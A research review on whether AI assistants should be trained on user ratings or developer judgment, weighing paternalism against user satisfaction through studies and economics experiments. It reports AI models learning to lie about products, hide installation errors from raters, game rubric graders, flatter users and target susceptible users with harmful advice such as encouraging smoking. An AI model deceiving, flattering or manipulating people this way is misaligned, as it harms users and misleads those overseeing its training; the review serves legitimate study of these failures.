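All of this holds only if the outcome information doesn't depend on what the assistant said. If the developer simulates the delivery with a language model and includes the whole chat in its prompt, the simulator may treat the false claim as fact and describe an 8K television arriving. The lie would then raise hindsight value too. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. They add that mistakes in the simulation won't give the assistant a reason to lie, as long as they don't depend on its words. This seems right about lying, but such mistakes could still do harm. If the simulator overrates one brand, training will reward the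 assistant for steering people to that brand.

A real customer's hindsight rating can fail the same condition. If she asks the assistant why the picture looks ordinary and it blames the broadcaster, her later rating again depends on what the assistant told her.

The developer also has to wait long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if people see *N* steps of results, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is off by at most

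$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Without the factor γ to the power *N* + 1, this would be the largest possible difference, so the factor is the share of the possible error that remains. When γ is 0.9, 31% remains after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. When γ is 0.99, distant consequences matter much more, as they would with a divorce, and 60% remains after fifty steps.

### Raters who see only part of what the assistant did

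*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed a closely related problem, in which raters see only part of what an assistant did. For example, ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs up or down without having seen the web pages it drew on.

Let *G* be the true value of everything that happened, and let *G* with the subscript "obs" be the value a rater would expect after seeing only part of it. Then

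$$G_{\text{obs}}=G+E^{+}-E^{-}$$

where *E*⁺ is the amount by which the rater overestimates the result and *E*⁻ the amount by which they underestimate it. With unlimited comparisons, standard training produces an assistant that makes the average of the observed value as high as possible. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization has the same problem.

Suppose the resulting assistant looks better to raters than the best possible one but is actually worse. Then either raters' overestimation, *E*⁺, must have gone up or their underestimation, *E*⁻, must have gone down. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the assistant gets higher scores by increasing overestimation, and overjustification when it reduces underestimation but leaves the user worse off. Their central theorem is that at least one of these must occur.

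In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs two pieces of graphics software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never attempted one. Raters who rarely suspect hiding will train the assistant to hide its errors. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default. Raters who are too suspicious of a log with no such message will train the assistant to print a long one they would rather not read. Telling raters to be more suspicious may therefore only replace hidden errors with needlessly long logs.

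One of their results is more favourable to deference. If raters knew exactly how the assistant tends to behave and reasoned perfectly from this knowledge, their ratings would be right on average, even if they saw nothing of the task. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but users who learn from experience that an assistant exaggerates will come somewhat closer to it.

A developer might try to correct the ratings by working out what the raters believed. This helps, but it may not be enough even if the developer knows those beliefs perfectly. In the graphics example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings give only an average value for the two outcomes. Someone who values them equally and someone who strongly prefers one could give identical ratings. In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced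 the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

They assume that what raters see depends only on what happened. They mention the case of an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures him that the money is growing, but they leave it out of the analysis. The shopper is in the same position as the saver, because she learned about the television from the assistant she was rating.

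### Correcting people's choices

These models show how ratings go wrong, but they don't compare ratings with somebody else's judgment. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a comparison of this kind, between two robots whose owner sometimes gives orders that don't suit her own preferences. One always obeys, while the other estimates her preferences from her orders so far and does whatever best fits the estimate. If the estimating robot has a correct model of her and uses it optimally, it does at least as well as the obedient one on average. In the long run, its advantage is larger the worse her orders are.

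When a robot's model leaves out something its owner cares about, simply obeying her may be better. In simulations, robots with such gaps overruled their owner too often, and some did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant considerations obeyed more and still did better than the simply obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should, for now, err on the side of obedience. A developer has the same kind of gap if it judges televisions by price and sharpness and doesn't know that this shopper edits 8K video.

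They also propose a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period and counts how often its own estimate would have led it to refuse a first order. If this happens often, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. Before discounting ratings, a developer could similarly check how often its predictions contradict what users say they want. But the comparison is loose, because a rating is not an order and the robot has only one owner to learn about.

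Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, compare a planner who imposes one option on everybody with people who choose for themselves and make mistakes. For people with a given set of preferences, the expected loss from a policy is

$$\sum_i\,[\,u^*-u(i)\,]\;P(i)$$

where *u*\* is the value of their best option, *u*(*i*) is the value of option *i* to them, and *P*(*i*) is the probability that they end up with it. To compare two policies, we therefore need to know what the mistakes cost as well as how common they are.

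In one version, people choose their best option with probability α and otherwise choose without regard to their preferences. Suppose 80% of shoppers value an 8K set at 10 and a 4K set at 4, and the rest have the opposite values. Giving everyone an 8K set yields 8.8 on average. If shoppers who ignore their preferences pick at random, letting everyone choose yields 7 + 3α, which is better when α is above 0.6. If tastes are evenly split, giving everyone the same set yields only 7, and letting people choose is better for any α above zero. The more people's preferences differ, the more mistakes they can make before imposing one option on everyone becomes better.

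Getting better at choosing doesn't always strengthen the case for giving people more options. In one of Manski and Sheshinski's examples, where people choose among three shops, removing a particular shop does harm when people choose very badly, helps when they choose moderately well, and does harm again when they choose very well. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that finding the best policy takes knowledge that planners rarely have, and that economists should treat the planner as fallible too.

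### Three answers and two guides

The table lists three answers the shop's assistant could give the shopper. The scores, from 0 to 10, are invented for illustration. Her false belief adds 8 points to her rating of the false answer. The developer checks facts properly but thinks 8K is a waste of money, and this opinion adds 4 points to its estimate of the steering answer.

| Answer | True value to her | Immediate rating | Developer's estimate |
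|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: recommends the $1,438 8K set | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| False: claims that the $1,010 set is 8K | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Steering: admits that the $1,010 set is 4K but talks her into it | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Training on ratings reinforces the false answer, which is worth 7 less to the user than the honest one. Training on the developer's own estimate reinforces the steering answer, which is worth 3 less than the honest one, so relying on the developer's judgment is safer in this case.

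Following the ratings becomes the better option if she is a little harder to fool. Suppose she has heard that shopping assistants make things up, so her false belief adds only 6 points. The false answer then gets a 7, and the honest answer has the highest rating. She now loses nothing if the developer follows the ratings, but still loses 3 if the developer follows its own judgment.

The ranking also flips if the developer is more wrong about her. Suppose her false belief again adds 8 points, but a 4K set is useless for her work, and the shop refunds sets it described wrongly but not sets that customers regret buying. The steering answer might then be worth 0 to her. If the developer still values it at 9, she loses 8 points when the developer follows its own judgment and 7 when it follows the ratings.

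With the values in the table, following ratings leads the developer to the wrong choice only if the false belief adds more than 7 points, and following its own estimate does so only if the developer's values add more than 3. Below these thresholds, the scores can be badly wrong without doing any harm. Manski and Sheshinski make a similar point about doctors who choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. An error in a doctor's estimate of the risk matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the point where treatment becomes worthwhile.

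Deferring to ratings can be safer on average over many requests but risk a larger loss on a single request. Suppose a deceptive answer gets the highest rating in 10% of requests, causing a loss of 7 each time, while the developer's values mislead it in 30% of requests, causing a loss of 3 each time. If ratings and the developer's judgment each favour the best answer in all other requests, the average loss is 0.7 with ratings and 0.9 with the developer's judgment.

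The false answer is also easier to detect, because the shopper can check it against the label when the television arrives. If the assistant instead talks her into a 4K set, she may never find out what she missed. And using the developer's estimate means applying one firm's opinion about televisions to all its customers.

The developer could also combine the guides by giving each answer the lower of its two scores. In the table, the honest answer would get 8, the steering answer 5 and the false answer 1, so training would reinforce the honest one. This fails if both guides overrate the same answer, which might happen if users enjoy flattery that the developer has persuaded itself is good for them.

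### Training pressure on either guide

Training compares far more than three answers, which makes errors in a guide more dangerous. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a flaw that wins it an undeserved top score. The chance of finding at least one such answer is about 4% among four answers, 63% among a hundred and over 99% among five hundred. These chances are the same whether users or the developer assign the scores.

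Developers often write their own criteria as a rubric, a list of weighted requirements that another language model checks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics on medical and science questions and found two separate problems.

With a weak grader, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. Among the requirements that the grader newly marked as met, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical training. With a strong grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

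The other problem was the rubric itself, which a better grader could not fix. After medical training with the strong grader, judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while those without it preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The answers became more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it is easy to list what an answer should contain but much harder to list every way it could mislead.

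The judges in this study were language models, and each setting had only one training run. The study is evidence that assistants can game a developer's criteria, but it didn't compare rubrics with user ratings, so it doesn't show which of the two assistants game more.

Replacing ratings with a rubric doesn't necessarily get rid of flattery either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the exploits that appear in rubric training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric each time the grader scores an answer, so that a fixed template no longer reliably earns points.

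In practice, however, an assistant games ratings by fooling the user, who then has no reason to complain, whereas it can game a rubric by fooling only the grader. The user may well notice that the answer is bloated or wrong, so a developer that trains on a rubric has a good reason to keep collecting thumbs-down ratings. The developer can also read and rewrite a rubric, but it can't read or rewrite the reasons behind a million user ratings.

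### What the models assume

All of these models assume that a true utility exists apart from anyone's verdict, shown as θ, *G* or the "true value" column in the table. Manski and Sheshinski say they assume that people have stable preferences which they try but fail to satisfy, and that they set aside theories that question this.

The assumption is reasonable for a television. But if the woman who asks whether to leave her husband would be glad of either choice, there may be no single number to put in the column. The number also depends on who fills it in. If the developer uses its own view of marriage, her rating will count as an error whenever she disagrees, whereas if a defender of user sovereignty uses her rating, ratings can never be wrong. We therefore can't use the models to decide between believed and actual fulfilment, because we have to take a position on that before we can use them.

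*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) weakens the assumption by allowing that two options may not be comparable. A machine in this model scores options on several scales and remains undecided unless one option is clearly better. Leaving her husband might increase the woman's independence but worsen her finances, so the machine would have no ranking to impose on her. Several scales are also harder to estimate than one, so the machine would be less certain and would probably defer more often.

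Most of the models also treat preferences as fixed. If months of praise have changed what a writer wants from feedback, she will rate more praise highly even in hindsight. A model that takes her new preferences as given will then count the praise as a success.

The models of overruling also assume good intentions. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model shares its owner's goals, and Manski and Sheshinski's planner wants to maximise everyone's welfare. Neither includes a firm that earns more when it misjudges its users, which is the worry behind the incentive argument. Both models therefore probably make overruling people look safer than it would be in practice.

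They also don't count being overruled as a harm in itself. In the table, the shopper loses 7 points when the developer follows her ratings and 3 when it follows its own judgment. If the interference itself would bother her by more than 4 points, following her ratings would be better for her even in that case.

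## Experiments on whether ratings track what users get

Formal models can show how ratings might reward failure, but not how often people are fooled. Researchers have studied this in experiments, some with human participants and some with language models playing the users.

When users give a high rating to an answer that served them badly, they may have been wrong about a fact, or the researchers may have disagreed with what the users wanted. Only factual errors directly support the objection that ratings record believed fulfilment.

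### Chatbots trained to please simulated customers

Besides the shop in the television story, Liang and colleagues built simulated restaurant guides and online course catalogues. In each conversation, a customer has one absolute requirement and chooses among three options. Each option has a price and eight features, some of which may be unspecified. The chatbot can see all of this information, but the customer has to ask for it.

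During training, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, decided what to buy and then chose which of two shops had served it better. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller Llama models as chatbots. In one version, the simulated customer compared the shops as soon as the chats ended, while in the other it was first told whether its purchase met the requirement.

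As training on the immediate comparisons went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell, both measured on a scale from −1 to 1. In the shop, one chatbot trained this way ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought the wrong thing. The same chatbot trained with hindsight had lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher utility, at 0.18.

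Utility fell less, to −0.51, when the researchers trained directly on the comparisons without a reward model. Hindsight also worked when a much weaker model, the one the chatbot was built on, simulated the outcomes, giving a utility of 0.12. The restaurant and course tasks followed the same pattern as the shop task.

Some of the damage carried over to other tasks. On a test of whether a model can recognise made-up answers, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop. After hindsight training instead, it was 58%.

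### Shoppers who learned what they had bought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each participant received a shopping scenario with a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

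| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result was known | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer relying only on the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and slightly preferred the one that misled people. Once participants knew the results, the misleading chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the other's barely changed.

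The researchers also checked whether people who gave higher immediate ratings had made better purchases. The correlation was significant for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not for the other one. This is a problem for any developer that uses ratings to monitor its assistant, because ratings may be informative while the assistant is honest and become uninformative once training on them has made it dishonest. With about 100 people per chatbot, though, the study could have missed a weak correlation.

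These shoppers were wrong about facts, so the study directly supports the believed-fulfilment objection. They also corrected their own judgements, without needing researchers to tell them that 8K was a foolish thing to want or that they should have been less satisfied. A defender of user sovereignty could therefore accept the whole result and ask developers to collect hindsight ratings.

The study is weaker evidence about how often this happens with real assistants, partly because a language model gave the training feedback and because developers mix user ratings with other rewards. To check whether the model was a fair substitute for people, Liang and colleagues had 30 participants judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and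 a majority vote doesn't show how many participants saw through the false claims.

The tasks also had a checkable right answer, because a product either met the requirement or didn't. The researchers assigned the requirement, and participants finished in about five minutes without spending their own money. Someone about to spend $1,010 might read the label first, but many questions that people ask an assistant have no equivalent source to check.

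A chatbot trained with hindsight could still mislead customers about the products they didn't buy. In one example, a simulated customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two that qualified, at $950 and $770, and a third at $584 whose data didn't mention the racks. The chatbot said that only the $950 machine qualified, and the customer bought it. The machine met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain afterwards, despite having paid $180 too much. The customer would have discovered this only by seeing the data for the other machines too, which the researchers tried in a separate version of the training.

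### Users who cannot see whether a task was done

Wen and colleagues had already found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). Their raters also made factual errors. But they were evaluating answers for the researchers, so their errors were about whether an answer was correct, not whether they had got something they wanted for themselves.

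A newer experiment, *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), studies what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for weeks. Small language models carried out tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. In the first set of tasks, the models shopped online for users who always knew whether the purchase was right.

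When the model's work was judged by the true outcome, its score on a separate test rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose almost as fast and then fell. Kongsilp continued five such runs, in which the model also saw the user's comments, for a year. Their final scores averaged 5.

Kongsilp also tried using the users' explicit verdicts, the closest of these conditions to a thumbs up. None of the accepted attempts was a failure, but clear praise was so rare that each run had at most seven attempts to learn from in two weeks. The runs finished anywhere between 14 and 61.

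Kongsilp trained a separate model to extract more information from what users said in their reactions. An early version scored politeness as approval. When one shopper asked for men's loafers, got nothing, and warmly thanked the assistant for trying before leaving, the model gave that reaction the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after training on a few such cases on the first night, which mostly meant that the shopping model stopped buying anything.

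These shoppers knew they had no loafers and were being polite, so the mistake lay in how their words were interpreted. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It counted only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs did well for two weeks, but they too had lost most of their gains by day 60, and Kongsilp leaves the reason open. A thumbs up is less ambiguous than a thank-you, but explicit reactions can have a similar problem, since Meta's users often gave hearts to farewells.

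Kongsilp then moved the models to a customer-service test in which customers see the conversation but not the company's database. In one case, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer believed it had and thanked it. The interpreting model correctly judged the thanks to be sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures.

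Over 30 days, training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate across all test tasks from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, but with three runs of each method, the difference between them isn't statistically significant. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the model trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and the one trained on customers' reactions at 2%.

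The airline customers, who had the kind of false belief that the objection describes, were played by another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what false satisfaction does to training than of how often real customers are fooled. These models learned from so few examples that a few bad ones could ruin a training run, whereas a single mistaken click would matter very little among Meta's million rows.

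Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's judgment only where the user could check the result, and combining it with verified outcomes where those exist. A developer could apply this to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by giving full weight to a rating of code the user has run, and less weight to a rating of a claim the user cannot check.

### Advice that tells people they are right

Advice about a quarrel can rarely be checked against a database. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users say they did or plan to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected posts where the forum had judged the poster to be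 in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes based on the forum and read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be agreeable or critical.

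After the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

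Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable responses 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI and not a person lowered their rating of it but had no significant effect on how much the reply changed their judgment. So a user can be sceptical enough to rate a reply lower and still be influenced by it as much.

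A developer that trains on ratings like these will probably get a more agreeable assistant, but it is less clear that the participants made a mistake. Whether someone owes an apology is mainly a moral question, and for the imagined disputes the study used a Reddit forum's verdict as the standard. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms, though their results about the models held up when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. The real conflicts had no outside verdict, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

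The experiments also compared agreeable replies with critical ones and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreeable replies making people too sure of themselves and how much came from critical replies making them doubt themselves.

So the researchers disagreed with the participants mostly about values, but the participants may also have made a factual error about the adviser. Many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only echoing them, and its replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Someone who wanted an impartial opinion from it had only believed fulfilment, because they wrongly thought they had received one.

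To test this, the researchers would have needed to ask people what they wanted from the conversation, tell them afterwards how the chatbot had been set up, and let them rate it again. Some participants would presumably have lowered their ratings. Others might have said that they had wanted support and received it.

A developer may have reason to discount these ratings even if every participant would stand by them. The other person in the quarrel also has an interest in getting an apology, but can't rate the conversation. A developer that makes its assistant less agreeable for that person's sake isn't being paternalistic towards the user.

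### Models that treat some users differently

Users vary in how much they reward agreement, and a model can learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers. Even when these users were rare, the models learned to identify them and give them harmful answers, while behaving well towards everyone else.

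Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, studied when this happens. They trained 11 models of different sizes in three settings: a counselling chatbot for people with ongoing problems such as drinking, a general chatbot that people ask about taking up something harmful, and a chatbot that discusses politics. Half of the simulated users rewarded short-sighted or one-sided answers. One language model predicted how satisfied each user would be, and another scored how harmful the answers were.

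In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin, in wording that suggests they want approval. The chatbot calls the idea smart and tells them to go for it. When a tired new parent asks for healthy ways to cope with stress and mentions that a friend suggested smoking, the chatbot recommends relaxation techniques and seeing a doctor.

Larger models were less likely to exploit the susceptible users in the counselling setting (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more likely to do so in the advice (0.81) and politics (0.72) settings. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to the conversation setup. Merely telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist removed the tendency of larger models to behave worse. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit cue that caution is needed, but they are also better at detecting when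 someone wants approval.

The protection in the counselling setting came from earlier safety training, not from size itself. Two mid-sized models without that training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots. A developer also couldn't have relied on testing the models beforehand, because several showed no sign of treating users differently at the start, and one of these later became worse than the smallest models.

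Some models trained on user satisfaction earned high ratings with safe answers, so the training didn't force models to do harm. In both advice settings, the simulated users gave higher ratings to answers that included questions for them. This is slight evidence against the worry that users would give lower ratings to an assistant that helps them reason to their own conclusions, although real people may be less patient than simulated users.

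The researchers wrote some of the users to want an excuse to drink and others to want agreement with their politics, and disagreed with what both groups wanted. The drinker wanted encouragement and got it, though few people would defend a counselling chatbot that gives it. An objection to the chatbot's answer has to rest on his long-term good, or on the developer's own refusal to help him harm himself. The political setting is more disputable, because the researchers counted neutrality as the right answer and the users didn't ask for it. The aspiring fashion model might also have underestimated the risks of smoking, which would be a factual error, but the experiment scored only how strongly the chatbot encouraged the user.

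### Following advice without feeling better

To avoid these problems, a developer might count advice as good if people act on it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested what happens to people who take an assistant's advice. They recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They used the May 2024 version, from well before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

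Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and whether it had personal information about the participant. A control group talked about hobbies and interests. Participants reported their mood and well-being before and after the chat, and again two to three weeks later.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice (77.7% when the chatbot had personal information and 73.6% when it didn't). Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, and people followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

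The people who received personal advice felt slightly worse for a while, and in the longer term their well-being was no different from the control group's. Harmful advice doesn't explain this. A filter checked every message, and a later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages might have contained harmful advice, none of which reached participants.

The study shows no additional benefit over a chat about hobbies, but it doesn't show that the advice did nothing for the people who followed it. The control group had an attentive conversation too, and no group went without one. General well-being is also a demanding measure for a single conversation. Someone who wanted help preparing for an interview may have got it without being any happier three weeks later.

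Luettgau and colleagues did not find that users were wrong about the facts. The researchers chose well-being as the outcome to measure, but they let participants report their own well-being rather than imposing a view of a good life on them. The comparison between the groups doesn't show whether people who rated their conversation highly did better or worse than others, so it provides little evidence about believed fulfilment.

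It does count against treating compliance as proof that people benefited. Even people's reports that they followed advice may be weak evidence that they did, since 59.5% of those who had only talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This reluctance gives users some protection against an assistant that justifies bad advice poorly, but less against one that training has made good at justifying it convincingly.

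## Experiments and surveys on people who overrule others' choices

Users sometimes give high ratings to answers that served them badly, so a developer may prefer to rely on its own judgment. That will help users only if the people judging are good at working out what strangers want. Economists have tested this by letting volunteers decide which options other people may choose from. Many volunteers judged what was good for a stranger by what they wanted for themselves.

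### Removing options from a stranger's menu

For *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2020), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels recruited 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne to act as "choice architects". Each architect saw menus of three payment plans for a later participant, the chooser. On one menu, the chooser could get €15 in six months, or €2 today and €12 in six months, or €4 today and €2 in six months. On every menu, plans that paid more today paid less in total. The architect decided which plans the chooser could pick from and had to leave at least one.

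The researchers tried to rule out other reasons for removing a plan. Architects could send the chooser a message or mark a plan with a warning, so they didn't need to remove it just to express an opinion. Architects' pay didn't depend on what the chooser received. Choosers ranked all three plans without knowing which were available and got the highest-ranked one that was, so removing a plan couldn't save them effort or spare them temptation.

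Architects still removed the least patient plan 32.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the middle plan and 5.1% for the most patient one. About 38% never removed anything. In 65% of the cases where they removed a plan, they said this made the chooser better off, and one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

The architects removed slightly more plans when the researchers delayed every payment by a week, so that no plan offered money on the spot. They should have removed fewer if they were worried that people find immediate rewards too hard to resist, which is how behavioural economists often justify such restrictions. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the architects simply disapproved of impatience.

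The architects gave some weight to what choosers said about themselves. They let impatient choosers who regretted their decisions take about €0.31 less up front than impatient choosers who were happy with theirs, a modest difference given that the average limit was about €3.25.

In another condition, both payments came on the same day, but one was in an experimental currency whose exchange rate only the chooser knew, so the architects had no reason to disapprove of the chooser's priorities. They restricted the menu and called the restriction helpful in 11.7% of rounds, down from 26.0% in the main condition. A developer may likewise find it easy to accept that a shopper needs 8K, a private fact about her work, but much harder to accept that a writer wants praise.

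### Projecting ideals and projecting mistakes

An architect who knows little about a chooser has to guess what would be good for him. Ambuehl and colleagues represent her guess with the equation

$$m=u-c$$

where *c* is how patiently she expects him to choose, *u* is how patiently she thinks he should choose, and *m* is the size of his mistake. She may base these guesses on herself, but there are two ways to do so, and they have opposite effects.

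If architects assume that other people make the same mistakes they do, those who keep taking the quick money and regretting it will restrict others heavily. If they instead assume that other people share their ideals, or ought to, the patient architects will be the strictest. To find out which was happening, the researchers measured each architect's own patience in an online session three to six days before the laboratory session.

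More patient architects were stricter. Among those who removed any plans, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less up front than the least patient did, out of a maximum possible difference of €5. So the architects were projecting their own ideals onto choosers, rather than their own mistakes.

The architects who never removed a plan had the same tendency. When the researchers made everyone pick a single plan for the chooser, the patient architects in this group also picked patient plans. The group had apparently left choosers alone because they didn't want to interfere, not because they understood them better. A developer that defers to its users may be no better at predicting what they want than one that overrules them.

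The architects also tended to assume that choosers shared their preferences, a bias called the false consensus effect. The least patient architects expected choosers with a free choice to take about €1.30 more up front than the most patient architects expected. The bias led some patient architects to restrict more people than they realised. In the most patient quarter of those who removed plans, 29.5% underestimated how many choosers their limits would affect, compared with 9.0% in the least patient quarter. Telling architects how people had chosen didn't reduce the bias.

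The harm in this experiment was probably small. The limits would have affected only about 5.6% of choosers on average, fewer than the architects believed. Ambuehl and colleagues also take no position on whether choosers were worse off, and someone who prefers €4 now and €2 later to €15 later may well be making a mistake. But the limits would have affected the people whose choices differed most from what the architects thought right, and a developer that overrules users will tend to affect the users who differ most from its own view.

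Attitudes to real policies followed a similar pattern. The researchers asked people in Germany about taxes in Switzerland, which they wouldn't have to pay. Non-smokers were keener on tobacco taxes, and frequent binge drinkers were less keen on alcohol taxes. If the binge drinkers had been projecting their mistakes onto others, they should have wanted the alcohol tax more. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory results, because people who avoid a product may also know more about its risks.

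These results support Harsanyi's warning against judging other people's good by one's own tastes. An engineer who likes blunt criticism of her drafts may decide that writers who give praise high ratings are mistaken. She may also overestimate how many of them would thank her for correcting them.

### Whether people defer to an informed choice

In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) tested whether people stop interfering once the person choosing knows the facts. A chooser could take €15 for certain or play a lottery with an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of nothing. An architect who knew the odds could either impose one of the options or let the chooser decide.

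In an experiment with 600 choice architects, 22% imposed an option when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, compared with about 8% when he knew them exactly. In an earlier experiment with 300 architects, Grossmann varied the chooser's knowledge by letting him watch between zero and 1,000 draws of the lottery. Architects generally intervened less often the more draws he saw.

This is encouraging for briefed ratings, which users give after hearing the facts. Most people seem willing to accept a stranger's judgment once they know it is informed. A few still aren't, and they may include people who write training rules.

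Most people also prefer informing someone to choosing for him, even when they know he is about to make a mistake. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) recruited 8,004 Americans for a first experiment and more than 6,000 for a second. Each participant decided whether to intervene in another person's choice between a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. The researchers told participants that this person had the odds wrong and was about to gamble, but would prefer the $4 if he knew the true odds.

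Some participants could take the choice away and give him the $4. Others could tell him the true odds and let him choose. About a third were willing to take the choice away, while more than 85% were willing to tell him the odds. He would end up with $4 either way, so people who cared only about the result would have intervened equally often. The results were similar whether he had miscalculated or had received false information, as the shopper did from her assistant.

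Most participants in this experiment wouldn't impose what the person would want if he were informed, even though they knew exactly what that was. A developer can only estimate it. By the participants' standard, the shop should brief the shopper and then ask for her rating. The comparison is imperfect, though, because discounting her thumbs up doesn't take away any choice about what she buys.

In the second experiment, some participants had to pick an option for the other person and couldn't leave the choice to him. About 70% gave him the $4. The rest gave him the gamble, although they knew that his informed preference was for the $4. They may have reasoned that the gamble pays $5 on average, which is reasonable but replaces his attitude to risk with theirs. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 35.4% of participants cared about the result and judged it by the other person's preferences, and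 that 17.5% cared about the result but used some other standard. Another 34.4% respected his preferences but would not restrict his freedom to choose.

### Knowing what an informed person would want

A developer that relies on predicted ratings has to estimate what an informed user would say, then act on that estimate even if the actual user disagrees with it. Grossmann's participants had trouble with both tasks.

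The architects estimated how many people would take the €15 if they knew the odds. In the larger experiment, architects who preferred the €15 themselves gave estimates about 16 percentage points higher than those who preferred the lottery. Both groups were predicting the same people's informed choices, so at least one group's estimates must have been quite inaccurate.

For one chooser who didn't know the odds, Grossmann told the architects which option he would take if he did. Those who intervened used this information, but gave their own preference about as much weight. Grossmann's model describes an architect who values option *z* at

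$$W(z)=\phi\,U(z)+(1-\phi)\,V(z)$$

*U*(*z*) is 1 if the architect prefers option *z* and 0 otherwise, *V*(*z*) is 1 if the chooser prefers it and 0 otherwise, and φ is the weight the architect gives to her own taste. An architect who only wanted to correct the chooser's ignorance would have a φ of 0 and would do whatever he would want if informed. If the chooser makes no mistakes, the model predicts that the architect will let him choose when φ is below one-half and will otherwise impose her own favourite.

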